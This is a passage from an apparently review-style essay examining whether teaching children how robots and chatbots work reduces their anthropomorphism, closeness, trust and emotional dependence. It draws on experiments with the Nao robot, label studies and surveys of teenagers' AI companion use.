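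The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether children's beliefs could account for these effects. The analysis estimates how much the robot's statements lowered anthropomorphism, and how strongly anthropomorphism is related to closeness among children who heard the same statements. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect on closeness that may be due to the change in belief. In this analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for part of the effects on closeness and trust. Children's sense of how similar the robot was to them helped account for the effect on closeness, but not on trust.

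This is the most direct evidence from children that belief, trust and closeness are linked. It doesn't prove that belief was the cause, because the researchers randomly assigned the statements but not the children's beliefs. A child who found the robot dull after it listed its limits might have rated it as both less human and less of a friend for that reason.

The three Amsterdam experiments produced these results:

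| Children | What they learned | Anthropomorphism | Personal trust | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144, aged 8–9 | An adult said what the robot lacked | Fell | Fell | No significant change |
| 168, aged 7–10 | A person was controlling the robot | Fell | No significant change | No significant change |
| 276, aged 8–10 | The robot said what it lacked and that it was a machine | Fell | Fell | Fell |

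The difference in sample size could explain why the first and third experiments found seemingly conflicting results on closeness. If such explanations lower closeness by a *d* of 0.3, the first experiment had about a 44% chance of detecting the effect. The third had about a 70% chance, assuming its groups were equal in size. With those chances, it would not be surprising for one result to be significant and the other not.

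The change of speaker may also have mattered. In 2020, the researchers chose an adult because children find adults more credible than robots. They also worried that a robot explaining its own limits would seem to have the self-awareness it was denying. Both reasons suggest that the robot would be the less effective speaker. But the robot stays as friendly as before when an adult does the explaining. If the robot itself says it has no feelings, its behavior changes, and children may feel less close to it because it is less pleasant to be with.

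Having a robot describe itself doesn't seem to be enough to reduce children's closeness to it or trust in it. In *The wizard and I*, the robot described itself to half of the children. Those children saw it as less similar to themselves than the other children did, but they did not feel less close to it or trust it less.

The content of the explanations is a less likely reason for the difference. The robot in 2023 mentioned the capacities it lacked and that it was a machine, but the adult in 2020 had also covered both points, telling the children several times that Nao was a machine. An experiment that randomly assigned children to hear the same sentences from an adult or the robot would show how much the speaker matters.

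The 2023 result helps to explain the fall in trust. Children trusted the robot less even when it admitted its limits, so seeming to hide them was probably not the only reason children trusted Nao less in 2020. The children probably came to doubt that the robot meant well or was honest in some broader sense.

The results also changed the interpretation of the Amsterdam researchers' work as a whole. Before the third experiment, van Straten said in a 2021 University of Amsterdam article that children may see robots as potential friends "regardless of their knowledge" of how the machines work and what they can't do. CORDIS's *Future friends?*, a European Commission summary of the wider project, says that transparency can reduce both trust in a robot and the sense of friendship with it. The two statements are compatible, since a child can feel less close to a robot and still call it a friend.

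### Which missing capacities matter

Because the Amsterdam explanations denied a robot's feelings and understanding together, they can't show which absence matters more to a child. *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) separated the two. American children aged 6 to 9 saw pictures of four Nao robots that differed only in colour, each described as having different capacities. The first could understand, remember and choose, but had no emotions or bodily feelings. The second could feel happy, sad or loving, but couldn't understand things. The third could feel only hunger, pain and tiredness. The fourth had none of these capacities.

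In the more careful of their two rating studies, they checked that the children had understood the descriptions. The 96 children then answered each question on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). Their average answers were:

| Robot | Would like to be friends | How nice it is | Would like to learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands only | 2.03 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| Has emotions only | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.62 |
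| Has bodily feelings only | 1.75 | 2.02 | 1.51 |
| Has none of these | 1.27 | 1.56 | 0.99 |

Children were more willing to befriend a robot with any kind of mind than one with none, but they were equally willing whether its mind could only understand or only feel.

This is a difficulty for lessons that focus on feelings. If a child learns that a chatbot has no emotions but still thinks it understands her, her view of it is close to the description of the first robot, which children found as appealing a friend as any of the robots. To make the chatbot less appealing, a teacher would have to persuade her that it doesn't understand her either, and that claim is harder to defend.

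A lesson about feelings might affect personal trust more. Children rated the robot with emotions as nicer than the one that could only understand (*d* = 0.45), though niceness is only one part of personal trust. A further study tested trust in answers. In it, 48 children heard two robots give different names for an unfamiliar object and chose one. Children aged about seven and a half and older tended to believe the robot that could understand over the one with emotions. Another 48 children chose which robot's sharing they would copy, and they showed no preference between those two.

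The descriptions had a much larger effect on the wish for friendship than the Amsterdam explanations had on closeness. The difference between the understanding robot and the robot with no capacities was a *d* of 0.70, while the effect on closeness among the children who met Nao was 0.19. But the two experiments measured different things. The children in Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's experiment never met a robot. They judged four descriptions one after another, which made the differences hard to miss and may have suggested that their answers should differ too. Saying you would rather befriend one pictured robot than another is also easier than feeling less close to a robot you have just danced with.

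Information about a machine may therefore matter more to children before they have used it than afterwards. If so, lessons would work best before children start using companion chatbots. No experiment here tested that directly, since the Amsterdam children heard their explanations during the meeting.

### Differences with age

In the same rating study, older children were less willing to befriend any of the robots, by about 0.2 of a point for each year of age. The earlier version of the study, with 95 children, did not find this decline. The effect of the descriptions on friendship did not clearly depend on age in either version, so six-year-olds and nine-year-olds who hear that a robot has no mind may lose interest in befriending it by a similar amount.

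Their judgements of niceness did change with age, and only children from about six and a half rated the robot with emotions as nicer than the one with no capacities. If younger children don't yet connect feelings with being nice, telling them that a chatbot has no feelings may do little to change their personal trust in it.

*Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age* (Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider age range, with 147 children aged 5 to 12. The children played a bargaining game with a robot and with another child. In this kind of game, one player proposes how to split something, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The players swap roles over several rounds, so they can respond in kind to fair or unfair offers.

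Children reciprocated with the robot much as they did with the other child, a clear sign that they treated it socially. Children aged 8 to 10 reciprocated less than younger and older children, whether their partner was the robot or the child. Children's answers about closeness, trust and social support from the robot also varied with age. Almost all the children in the Amsterdam experiments were 8 to 10, so a six-year-old or a twelve-year-old might respond differently to the same explanations. None of the experiments on explaining robots included anyone over 13, although many worries about companion chatbots concern teenagers.

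### From one meeting to months of use

The Amsterdam experiments tested explanations at children's first meeting with a robot, when there is most anthropomorphism to reduce. *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?* (2024) followed children through six rounds of questions. Their anthropomorphism peaked after they first interacted with the robot, stayed level for a short time and then declined. Some of it would therefore probably have faded without an explanation, and a lesson given a few months later might look less effective only because there was less left to reduce.

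The decline may not carry over to chatbots. Robots of this kind soon run out of new things to do, and children get bored. The dissertation *Children and social robots* reports that slightly under 30% of children used a robot consistently over eight weeks. A child who has talked to a companion chatbot most evenings for half a year hasn't got bored, so we may learn very little about her from averages for children who mostly stopped using a robot.

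Long-term research also gives a reason to doubt that seeing a robot as a person makes children feel closer to it over time. In *Robots as social companions?*, Sharan, Peter and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked children about a robot's companionship and about social presence, the sense of being with a real social partner. If belief increased closeness, a stronger sense of social presence should predict more companionship later, but generally it didn't. Companionship predicted later social presence about half of the time. When the researchers separated changes within each child from lasting differences between children, they found no consistent relationship in either direction.

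Feeling a robot's social presence isn't quite the same as believing it has a mind, so this doesn't contradict the 2023 mediation result. But that result came from a single meeting, and the link between belief and closeness may weaken or reverse once a child has known a machine for weeks.

The demonstrations in the 2020 experiment would transfer to a lesson on chatbots less well than the rest of it. The adult told children that they couldn't really talk to Nao because it couldn't react to whatever came into their heads, and Nao then failed to handle the word "pizza". A chatbot would handle it easily, perhaps by calling pizza a good choice and asking about toppings. A teacher who copied the Dutch script would therefore make claims about chatbots that her pupils could disprove in seconds, and they might then doubt the rest of what she said. She would need a different demonstration, such as asking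 a chatbot for its favourite colour in several new conversations and comparing the answers.

The timing would also be hard to copy. The Dutch children heard 14 explanations during their 12 minutes with the robot and answered questions straight afterwards. A pupil who has a lesson on Tuesday and opens a chatbot on Saturday night has nobody beside her to interrupt with explanations. If the robot explanations lowered closeness by only about 0.2, a single lesson several days earlier would probably do less, unless children's closeness to chatbots is easier to change. It might be, because chatbots have no body, and Van Straten and colleagues note that people anthropomorphize physical robots more than virtual ones.

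The children had no bond with Nao when the adult began to explain, so the experiments also measured only whether closeness formed, not whether an existing bond faded. The study by Turkle and colleagues still comes closest to testing an existing bond. They explained the robots after the children had met them and found the children's sense of companionship intact, but those bonds were very new. None of the experiments measured emotional dependence, which is very unlikely to develop in 12 minutes.

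## Why affection can survive knowing that it is a machine

The Dutch children who stopped saying that a robot could think still felt almost as close to it as the other children did. Children seem to do something similar with chatbots. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies in which under-18s used chatbots built on language models. In 20 of the studies, children formed what the review calls social ties with the chatbot. In eight, they showed dual awareness, which means knowing that something is a machine while still treating it socially. (The review's term is "dual consciousness".)

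Jayathilake and Ma give the hypothetical example of a child who says that a chatbot is programmed by humans but still asks about its favourite colour. They cite no study in which a child did this. A real case is the 14-year-old in the science museum study, one of the eight, who helped to rename ChatGPT while expecting it to deny having feelings.

### What the counts can show

These figures are counts of papers, not children. The reviewers worked from quotations and observations, so a few children's remarks could be enough to put a paper on a list. The figures therefore don't show that 20 in 35 children bond with chatbots, or that dual awareness is rarer than bonding. Researchers who never asked children what they thought the chatbot was were unlikely to find dual awareness.

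"Social ties" is also a broad category that includes treating the chatbot as a teacher, a game teammate or a reading companion. Even the narrower category of "strong emotional ties" includes children who called the chatbot "he" or "she". Only one of the 35 papers reports romantic relationships.

Six of the eight papers on dual awareness are also among the 20 on social ties. This overlap suggests that a child can know a chatbot is a machine and still feel affection for it, but one child in a study may have explained that the chatbot was a program while another made friends with it. Some of the eight are included because children compared the chatbot with Google or a calculator, which shows what they knew but not how they treated it.

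The review shows that people in several settings knew an AI was a machine and still treated it socially. It can't show how long this lasts, because most of the studies covered only one or a few sessions, usually with an educational chatbot. Jayathilake and Ma call this dual awareness the "most protective" outcome they found, but such short studies can't show that it protects anyone.

There are at least four explanations for why affection might survive knowledge, and they make different predictions about what a lesson could do.

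### Social habits that need no belief

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people respond socially to computers automatically, whatever they believe about them. Human brains evolved when only living things talked, praised or asked questions, so anything that does these things now triggers a social response. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly" and that anthropomorphism could not explain the results.

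The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested politeness. People usually rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when someone else does. A computer taught Stanford University students facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students then rated its performance on the same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings (5.6 against 4.5), even though it never called itself "I" or mentioned emotions. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people in these experiments responded socially to computers even when they explicitly denied that computers deserved it.

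If this is right, a pupil would still thank a chatbot even if a lesson changed everything she says about its mind. The original researchers described their participants as daily computer users, many of whom wrote their own programs. The participants therefore knew far more about computers than a child would learn in an afternoon lesson with dice.

But the politeness result has not replicated. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with the original scripts and 132 young adults in the Netherlands. The average rating was 5.7 in both groups. The original experiment had only about ten people in each group and found a *d* of roughly 1.6. The larger study would probably have detected an effect even a third of that size.

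Heyselaar suspects that people were polite in 1994 because a computer that praised itself was a novelty, and that the effect disappears as a technology becomes familiar. Another possibility she mentions is that people now expect computers to be connected, so they may have been polite on both machines. If novelty is the explanation, experience can remove the effect even though programming knowledge didn't, and children may gradually stop responding socially to chatbots without being taught to. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* notes the failed replication but says the effect is still likely with chatbots, because they are newer and give stronger social cues.

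*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test by combining experiments in which adults dealt with either a machine or a person that performed equally well. Negative numbers in the table mean a weaker response to the machine, and the scale is close to *d*.

| Response to the partner | Machine compared with person |
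|---|---|
| Seeing it as able to act on purpose | −0.71 |
| Helping it or sharing with it | −0.65 |
| Finding it likeable | −0.35 |
| Sense of being with someone | −0.28 |
| Seeing it as empathetic, responsive or easy to connect with | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Trusting it, by people's own account | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Telling it personal things | 0.03 (not significant) |

The strong version of the theory, that people treat machines just as they treat people, is clearly wrong for adults, who were less generous to machines and felt less guilt towards them. Yet they revealed about as much about themselves to machines as to people, even though they considered machines far less capable of acting on purpose. The estimate for confiding comes from only nine studies, and the search for studies ended in February 2024, so few of the machines can have been modern chatbots. Still, it suggests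 that confiding depends less on beliefs about a partner's mind than generosity does.

Automatic responses also don't adequately explain attachment. A reflex might make a boy say "thanks" to a chatbot, but he could do that often without missing the chatbot when the internet goes down. The experiments measured reactions during a single session, so even those that found automatic responses give little reason to think that a reflex can lead to attachment that lasts for months.

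### Pretending

Children often love things they know aren't real. The psychologist Marjorie Taylor interviewed many children about their imaginary companions and found that they generally knew they had made them up. Some even reminded the interviewer of it. A five-year-old can also adore a puppet on television while knowing that it's a puppet. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described a similar affection in 1956, when they gave the name "para-social" to the one-sided bond viewers form with a performer who seems to talk to them but doesn't know they exist.

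Jayathilake and Ma explain dual awareness as a "suspension of disbelief". The best support for this in their review comes from ten studies of chatbots that didn't look human, including an emu, a friendly tree and a lagoon. Children still treated them as characters with minds. The reviewers conclude that fluent conversation is enough to cause anthropomorphism, whatever the chatbot looks like. But children know that lagoons don't talk, so we would expect the same results if they were playing.

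If so, telling a child in a lesson that the chatbot has no feelings is like telling her that her teddy bear is full of stuffing. She might agree, perhaps impatiently, and keep playing with the chatbot as before. If she learned how to give a chatbot a personality, she might even play with it more.

It's hard to tell pretence from belief. In some of the reviewed studies, when chatbots fell silent, children said the chatbots were "hungry", "tired" or even "dead". A transcript would look the same whether a child was playing or serious. A researcher could find out more by asking whether the chatbot was really hungry or only hungry in the game, as psychologists do with imaginary companions.

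But Festerling and Siraj warn against treating children's anthropomorphism as mere pretend play. There are also good reasons to think a chatbot differs from an imaginary friend. The child invents everything an imaginary friend says, so it can't surprise her with "I missed you" or persuade her to stay for another hour. She can also end the game whenever she likes, and no company profits if she keeps playing.

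Some of what children do with chatbots isn't play. In the reviewed studies, children told chatbots about family conflicts and suicidal thoughts. Others were frustrated when a chatbot forgot what they had told it. Their frustration suggests that they wanted something from the chatbot that they couldn't make up, since a child who was only pretending that it knew her could also have pretended that it remembered.

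### Being answered

A child who tells a chatbot about a worry may want a reply. Putting a worry into words can make it clearer, and a kind answer can be calming. A chatbot also won't laugh, tell the rest of the class or get upset. A child could value all of this without believing that anyone was listening, just as people value keeping a diary although it doesn't answer.

According to Jayathilake and Ma, children often cared more about being heard by a chatbot than about the quality of its advice. In one study they cite, a chatbot meant to help sick children talk with their parents and medical staff was appealing because it was "unbiased, nonjudgmental, accessible". If benefits like these explain children's attachment, a lesson that never mentions them will leave the attachment largely intact.

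The strongest form of this explanation is that it makes no difference who or what replies. Researchers can test that by giving people the same replies and changing only the label. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues did this with German students aged 18 to 35 in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026). Each participant spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with a partner, on questions such as what they valued most in a friendship. Real people had written some of the partners' answers in advance, and a Google language model playing fictional 25-year-old students had written the others. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI, and the label was sometimes false.

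Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning greater closeness. Those who believed they had a human partner averaged 4.17, and those who believed they had an AI averaged 3.72, a small difference (*d* of about 0.25). Closeness rose during the conversation by nearly as much with a supposed AI (1.03 steps) as with a supposed human (1.21), so more than half of the final gap existed before the personal questions began.

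The participants' own behaviour may explain some of the remaining gap. They wrote less when they thought they were talking to an AI (182 words against 198), and people who wrote less felt less close. Kleinert and colleagues take the lower word count as a sign of lower motivation. People may also benefit less from a conversation when they contribute less to it.

The participants who believed they had an AI partner read about the treasured memories of a 25-year-old student they thought a machine had made up, and they still felt closer to their partner by the end. That also fits the pretence explanation, since readers become fond of characters in novels in much the same way. The experiment had no group who answered the questions without getting replies, so we can't tell how much of the closeness came from the replies.

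Other experiments measured how heard or supported people felt. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), AI messages made people feel more heard than human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. The two effects seem to have cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were accurate. It also describes an experiment in which people talked about their emotions for 25 minutes and benefited whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI.

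*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, most extensively tested the effect of labelling a message as human or AI. According to Hebrew University's summary of the nine studies, which included over 6,000 people, participants rated identical AI-written messages as more empathetic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. Suspecting that a human had used AI to write a message was enough to lower the ratings. The label had the largest effect on messages that expressed shared feeling and care, and people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human.

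So it does matter who answers, and the strongest form of the explanation is wrong. A weaker form still holds, in which people lose only some of the comfort when they learn that a machine is replying. They seem to lose mainly the part that depends on someone caring.

*The illusion of empathy*, a 2025 experiment, complicates even this. Participants judged how authentic a message was before and after learning who had written it. *The illusion of empathy* reports these averages:

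| Who the author turned out to be | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 3.78 | 2.08 |
| An unknown person | 3.80 | 2.15 |
| A friend | 3.83 | 4.35 |

Participants rated the stranger about as low as the AI, even though a stranger has feelings. They may have rated the AI low mainly because they had no relationship with it, rather than because it had no mind. If so, the AI label could matter much less to a child who has talked to the same companion chatbot every night for months, because she no longer thinks of it as a stranger. This is only a guess, since no one in the experiment had that kind of history with the AI.

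If a label lowers closeness by a *d* of about 0.25, a lesson will probably lower it by less. The labels changed people's belief about whether a human or a machine was replying, while a teenager who opens ChatGPT already knows it's a machine and would learn only how it works, which should usually be a smaller change in belief. This may not hold for a six-year-old who thinks the machine has feelings, because a lesson could change her beliefs much more. None of the label experiments described here reports results for young children.

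### Knowing something without thinking of it

A child may also know that a chatbot is a machine but not have this in mind while she is using it. Advertising researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Schools taught children that advertisements are meant to sell things, hoping this would protect them. But when Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper reviewed the research on food advertising in 2006, they found no clear sign that teenagers were less influenced than young children, although teenagers understand advertising much better.

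Esther Rozendaal and colleagues offered an explanation in 2011 that distinguished having knowledge about advertising from using it. To resist an advertisement, a child has to recognize it as one, remember what she knows about advertising and apply it, all while watching something designed to be funny or exciting. Children find it hard to stop and think at such moments. The researchers suggested that a general dislike or distrust of advertising might protect children better, because a feeling comes to mind with less effort than an argument.

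For lessons on chatbots, this predicts that pupils will do well on a quiz but respond to chatbots outside class just as they did before. It also predicts that practice in using the knowledge would help, as would anything that brought it to mind during a conversation, such as an on-screen reminder. Pupils who have repeatedly stopped in the middle of a friendly chat to ask why the chatbot said something might start doing so without a teacher, but only filling in a grid of word counts doesn't give them that practice.

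The comparison with advertising has limits. An advertisement may be over in thirty seconds, but a conversation with a chatbot leaves plenty of time to think. A child who remembers that advertisers want her money also has a reason to doubt that a pair of trainers will make her run faster, whereas knowing that a chatbot predicts the next word gives her no obvious reason to stop telling it about her day. A closer equivalent would be to teach her that the company behind a companion chatbot may profit when she stays longer, which at least gives her a reason to be suspicious when it asks her not to go.

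Forgetting also can't explain every case of dual awareness. The girl at the museum was aware that the chatbot had no feelings while she was renaming it. Researchers could find out how common this is by interrupting children during a conversation and asking what they are talking to. If a child looks surprised and loses interest, she had probably forgotten. If she says "a computer, obviously" and carries on typing, she already knew and would learn nothing from a reminder.

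### What users say about it

Adults who are fond of a chatbot often talk like the second child. In 2022, Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, Marita Skjuve and Asbjørn Følstad published interviews with 19 people who had become friends with Replika, a companion chatbot. The users saw this friendship as similar in many ways to friendship between people, but they said that the chatbot's artificial nature changed it. For example, they could shape the friendship around their own needs, because the chatbot had none of its own to consider.

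These users knew that Replika was software and still considered it a friend. Its being software was even part of the appeal, because people can talk to software at any hour without feeling that they are a burden. Telling such a user in a lesson that "it's only a program" may point out one of the things she likes about it.

These accounts need some caution. Someone who tells a researcher about her friendship with an app may say "I know it isn't real" because she expects the researcher to find the friendship strange and wants to seem sensible. She may also think differently late at night than she does in an interview. And people who agree to talk about a chatbot friendship are probably happier with it than those who have given it up. The interviews show that some people can describe knowing that the chatbot is a machine and feeling affection for it without sensing a conflict, but they can't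 show how many people do, or whether children would describe it in the same way.

Long use may also change what people believe. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* describes a small exploratory experiment in which friendly chats of about five minutes a day led participants to see AI chatbots as more empathetic and more alive. If this happens with children too, daily chats could weaken the effect of a single lesson.

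### Whether the bond does harm

None of these explanations implies that the affection harms anyone. If an attachment persists after a lesson, separate evidence is still needed to show that it is harmful. People who hope that lessons will reduce attachment often assume that it is.

*Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues, 2022) argues that a child's friendship with a robot can be useful. It starts from Aristotle's distinction between friendships based on usefulness, pleasure and good character. A robot can't be a friend of the last kind, because it has no character to admire and can't wish anyone well. But children are still learning how to be friends, and they learn partly by playing. A boy who comforts a robot practises noticing that someone might need comfort, even though the robot doesn't benefit. Children get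 the same practice with imaginary companions and toys they treat as people.

Opponents reply that the child may practise the wrong things. With a robot, he never has to wait, apologise or put up with a bad mood, so he might find other children harder work afterwards. He can also be cruel to it without consequences. Jayathilake and Ma found one study in which teenagers deliberately abused and manipulated chatbots. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose argument Constantinescu and colleagues discuss, thinks cruelty to a robot can reveal a bad character but kindness to it doesn't prove a good one. That may be true of adults, but it seems a harsh standard for a child who is still practising.

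Sherry Turkle's objection doesn't depend on such effects. As Festerling and Siraj describe it, she holds that a relationship with a person has a value no simulation can have, however much a child enjoys the simulation. Someone who accepts this will think a child is missing something even if she is cheerful, has plenty of friends and does well at school. Neither lessons nor trials can settle this disagreement, because it is about what matters in a life.

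The most important condition Constantinescu and colleagues attach to their defence is that designers should not present the robot as equivalent to a human companion, for instance by having it return a child's affection as if it were a true friend. A companion chatbot that says "I missed you" breaks this condition, so their argument gives it little support. The argument applies better to a chatbot such as ChaCha, which researchers built to help children talk about their feelings. Jayathilake and Ma single out ChaCha for encouraging children to share those feelings with their parents.

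Whether a bond does harm probably depends a lot on what the child does after the conversation. Suppose two 14-year-old girls each tell a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend. Both know it's a program, and both would rate how close they feel to it as four out of five. One works out what she wants to say and rings her friend, while the other feels better and doesn't ring.

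## Whether knowledge about AI protects against emotional dependence

A girl might be emotionally dependent on an AI app if she gradually stops telling her friends anything or can't settle at night when the app is down. Failing to make one phone call is not enough. Surveys rarely ask about either of the first two signs, so their figures need careful reading.

### How many children use chatbots for company

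Recent surveys put the share of children who use AI for company or support anywhere from 9% to 37%, largely because they ask different questions of different groups:

| Survey | What children reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US, ages 13–17, spring 2025 | Using AI companions for social interaction or relationships | 33% of all |
| US, ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Ever getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% of all |
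| US, ages 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
| UK, ages 8–17, August–September 2026 | Using a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | 9% of chatbot users |

The first row comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), which surveyed 1,060 teenagers and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. The survey's instructions excluded homework helpers and voice assistants, and gave examples such as customised digital companions and role-play with fictional characters, according to a presentation by the report's co-author, Michael Robb. The 33% includes teenagers who used companions for role-play or to practise conversation, so a boy who acts out battles with a cartoon villain could count. Only a little over one in ten companion users had gone to one for mental health advice or emotional support, according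 to Education Week (2025).

In the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 teenagers a narrower question and got the 12% in the second row. Another 2025 survey, by the Rithm Project, found that 18% of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support, according to Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026).

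Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children and found that 37% of those who use AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all the children surveyed, still far above Pew's 12%. Some of the gap may be real growth over six months, but "discussing your feelings or personal problems" also covers a child who once asked ChatGPT how to word an apology. Only 13% of AI users had such discussions at least once a week. Asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

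The British figure comes from the Ofcom survey of 2,004 children described in Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). An earlier Ofcom report from the same year found that 11% of children had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", according to Digit.fyi.

### How many show signs of dependence

The 2026 Common Sense Media survey also asked children who use AI about three signs of dependence:

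| Sign | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| A month without AI would be somewhat or very hard | 20% |
| Homework is hard to start or finish without AI | 16% of those who use it for homework |
| "Sometimes I feel that AI understands me better than most people do" | 11% |

In total, 29% of AI users reported at least one sign, as did 52% of daily users. Most of the 29% reported only one, and 4% of all AI users reported all three.

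This is weak evidence about emotional dependence. The second sign is about schoolwork, and the first could be too, since a 16-year-old facing exams might dread a month without AI as she would a month without a calculator. The third is more relevant, but it measures a belief about being understood, which a child can hold without needing the chatbot.

The third sign shows which children may be at risk. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 25% said it sometimes understood them better than most people do, compared with 3% of other users. Among those who found it very or pretty hard to make friends, 22% said so, compared with 8% of those who found it easy.

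One question in the 2025 survey comes closer to showing whether chatbots replace people. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that about a third of teenagers who use AI companions had chosen to discuss something important with one instead of a real person. But a teenager who did this once, out of embarrassment, would give the same answer as one who does it every night. None of the surveys cited here gives a good estimate of how many children are emotionally dependent on a chatbot, though the share is probably far below 29%.

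### Attachment, addiction or neither

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) questioned whether heavy reliance on ChatGPT should be called an addiction. They argued that there was too little evidence of people suffering harm or failing to function in daily life, which separates an addiction from a strong habit.

The questionnaires are another reason for doubt. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that researchers often measure attachment to AI with scales built for addiction. Someone who agrees that she would miss her chatbot scores as partly addicted, though most people would miss a friend too. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that dependence scales may also mix emotional reliance with practical reliance. It cites a study of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate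 dependence, which is too large a share for the label to mean much.

Other researchers think this scepticism risks missing people who need help. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments whose writers reported symptoms that match the criteria for behavioural addiction. Chatbots dominated their thoughts, and some had tried to quit and failed. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that teenagers described similar problems. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist quoted by Children and Screens, an American research organisation, says patients who struggle socially often "fall into a pit with AI companions".

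Both sides could be right if a small minority of children become dependent on chatbots and most don't. People who post about quitting a chatbot are the ones who had trouble with it, so their accounts show that serious cases exist but not how common they are. The sceptics' argument is about typical users, for whom there is little evidence of harm.

Better questionnaires would help find that minority. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, describes a 15-item scale by Kasturiratna and Hartanto that separates closeness to an AI from using it in place of human contact. The editorial suggests looking for people who repeatedly can't adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, and whose daily lives suffer as a result. It presents this as a proposal, not an established syndrome.

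### Do people who know more depend less?

The 2026 Common Sense Media survey asked the same adolescents about their dependence on AI and their knowledge of it, and both increased with use. Of the children who used AI daily, 40% said they knew "a lot" about how it works, compared with 21% of all the children, and daily users were also the most likely to report a sign of dependence. The daily users who felt knowledgeable may not be the ones who reported dependence, so these figures don't show that knowledge and dependence are correlated. But they also don't suggest that children who feel knowledgeable are safer.

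Children's confidence in their knowledge of AI was also a poor guide to what they knew. The survey counted "false" as the correct response to the statement that AI can tell truth from falsehood. Among children who said they knew a lot about AI, 37% got this right, compared with 35% of all children. Boys were more likely than girls to say they knew a lot (25% against 15%) but did no better on the questions.

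The test was a rough measure. Today's best models can often spot a false statement, so a well-informed teenager might reasonably mark the sentence as true. The other two statements were about whether companies train AI on what users type and whether AI is responsible for what it says. A child could get all three right without knowing that a chatbot predicts words.

Studies of students measure the link between AI knowledge and dependence statistically, but they rely on self-ratings. *Addicted to AI?* studied people training to be teachers and found no simple correlation between their self-rated AI literacy and their dependence on generative AI. Higher self-rated literacy was associated with lower dependence only after the study controlled for trust in AI and social norms around using it. Trainees who thought they knew more also tended to trust AI more, and those who trusted it more tended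 to be more dependent on it. Comparing trainees with equal trust removes that effect, and those who rated their knowledge higher then look less dependent.

The simple correlation may be more relevant to anyone planning a lesson, because a lesson can't hold a pupil's trust constant. If learning about AI makes pupils trust it more, as happened with some of the beginners who programmed Alexa, the extra trust could cancel any protection the knowledge gives. Nearly all the trainees rated their literacy close to the top of the scale, which makes any link hard to see. The researchers call for future studies to test knowledge instead of relying on self-ratings.

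*AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* found that students who were more dependent on AI were also more likely to use it for escape, company or entertainment, but that these links were weaker among students who rated their AI literacy higher. This might mean that knowledgeable students who rely on AI do so more for practical reasons, but it doesn't show that they rely on it less.

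Self-rated scales may not measure what a lesson teaches. *Beyond Overlap* used a dependence scale and a literacy questionnaire that includes the statement "I am always alert to the abuse of AI technology". A cautious person who has never heard of next-word prediction could strongly agree. On the dependence scale, people report, for example, whether they struggle to limit their time with chatbots. Someone who closely monitors her own habits might agree with both statements.

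In 2025 Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people who score lower on tests of AI knowledge are more receptive to AI, apparently because it seems more magical to them. This supports part of the hope behind teaching children how language models work, since learning how a trick works usually makes it less impressive.

But receptivity is an interest in using AI, which is different from depending on it. A child who finds chatbots magical may try one for a week and get bored, while another who has confided in one for a year may no longer find it magical but still feel unable to sleep without it. Knowledge about AI could usefully discourage some children from starting to use chatbots, but do little for those who already rely on one.

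*Human 2.0?* summarises research on Replika that drew on Reddit posts and interviews with 21 users. Two of the four main themes were that AI friends lack sentience and that they can become addictive. This suggests that adults can find the app addictive without believing it is sentient, although it is unclear from the summary whether the same users expressed both views.

### What does predict dependence

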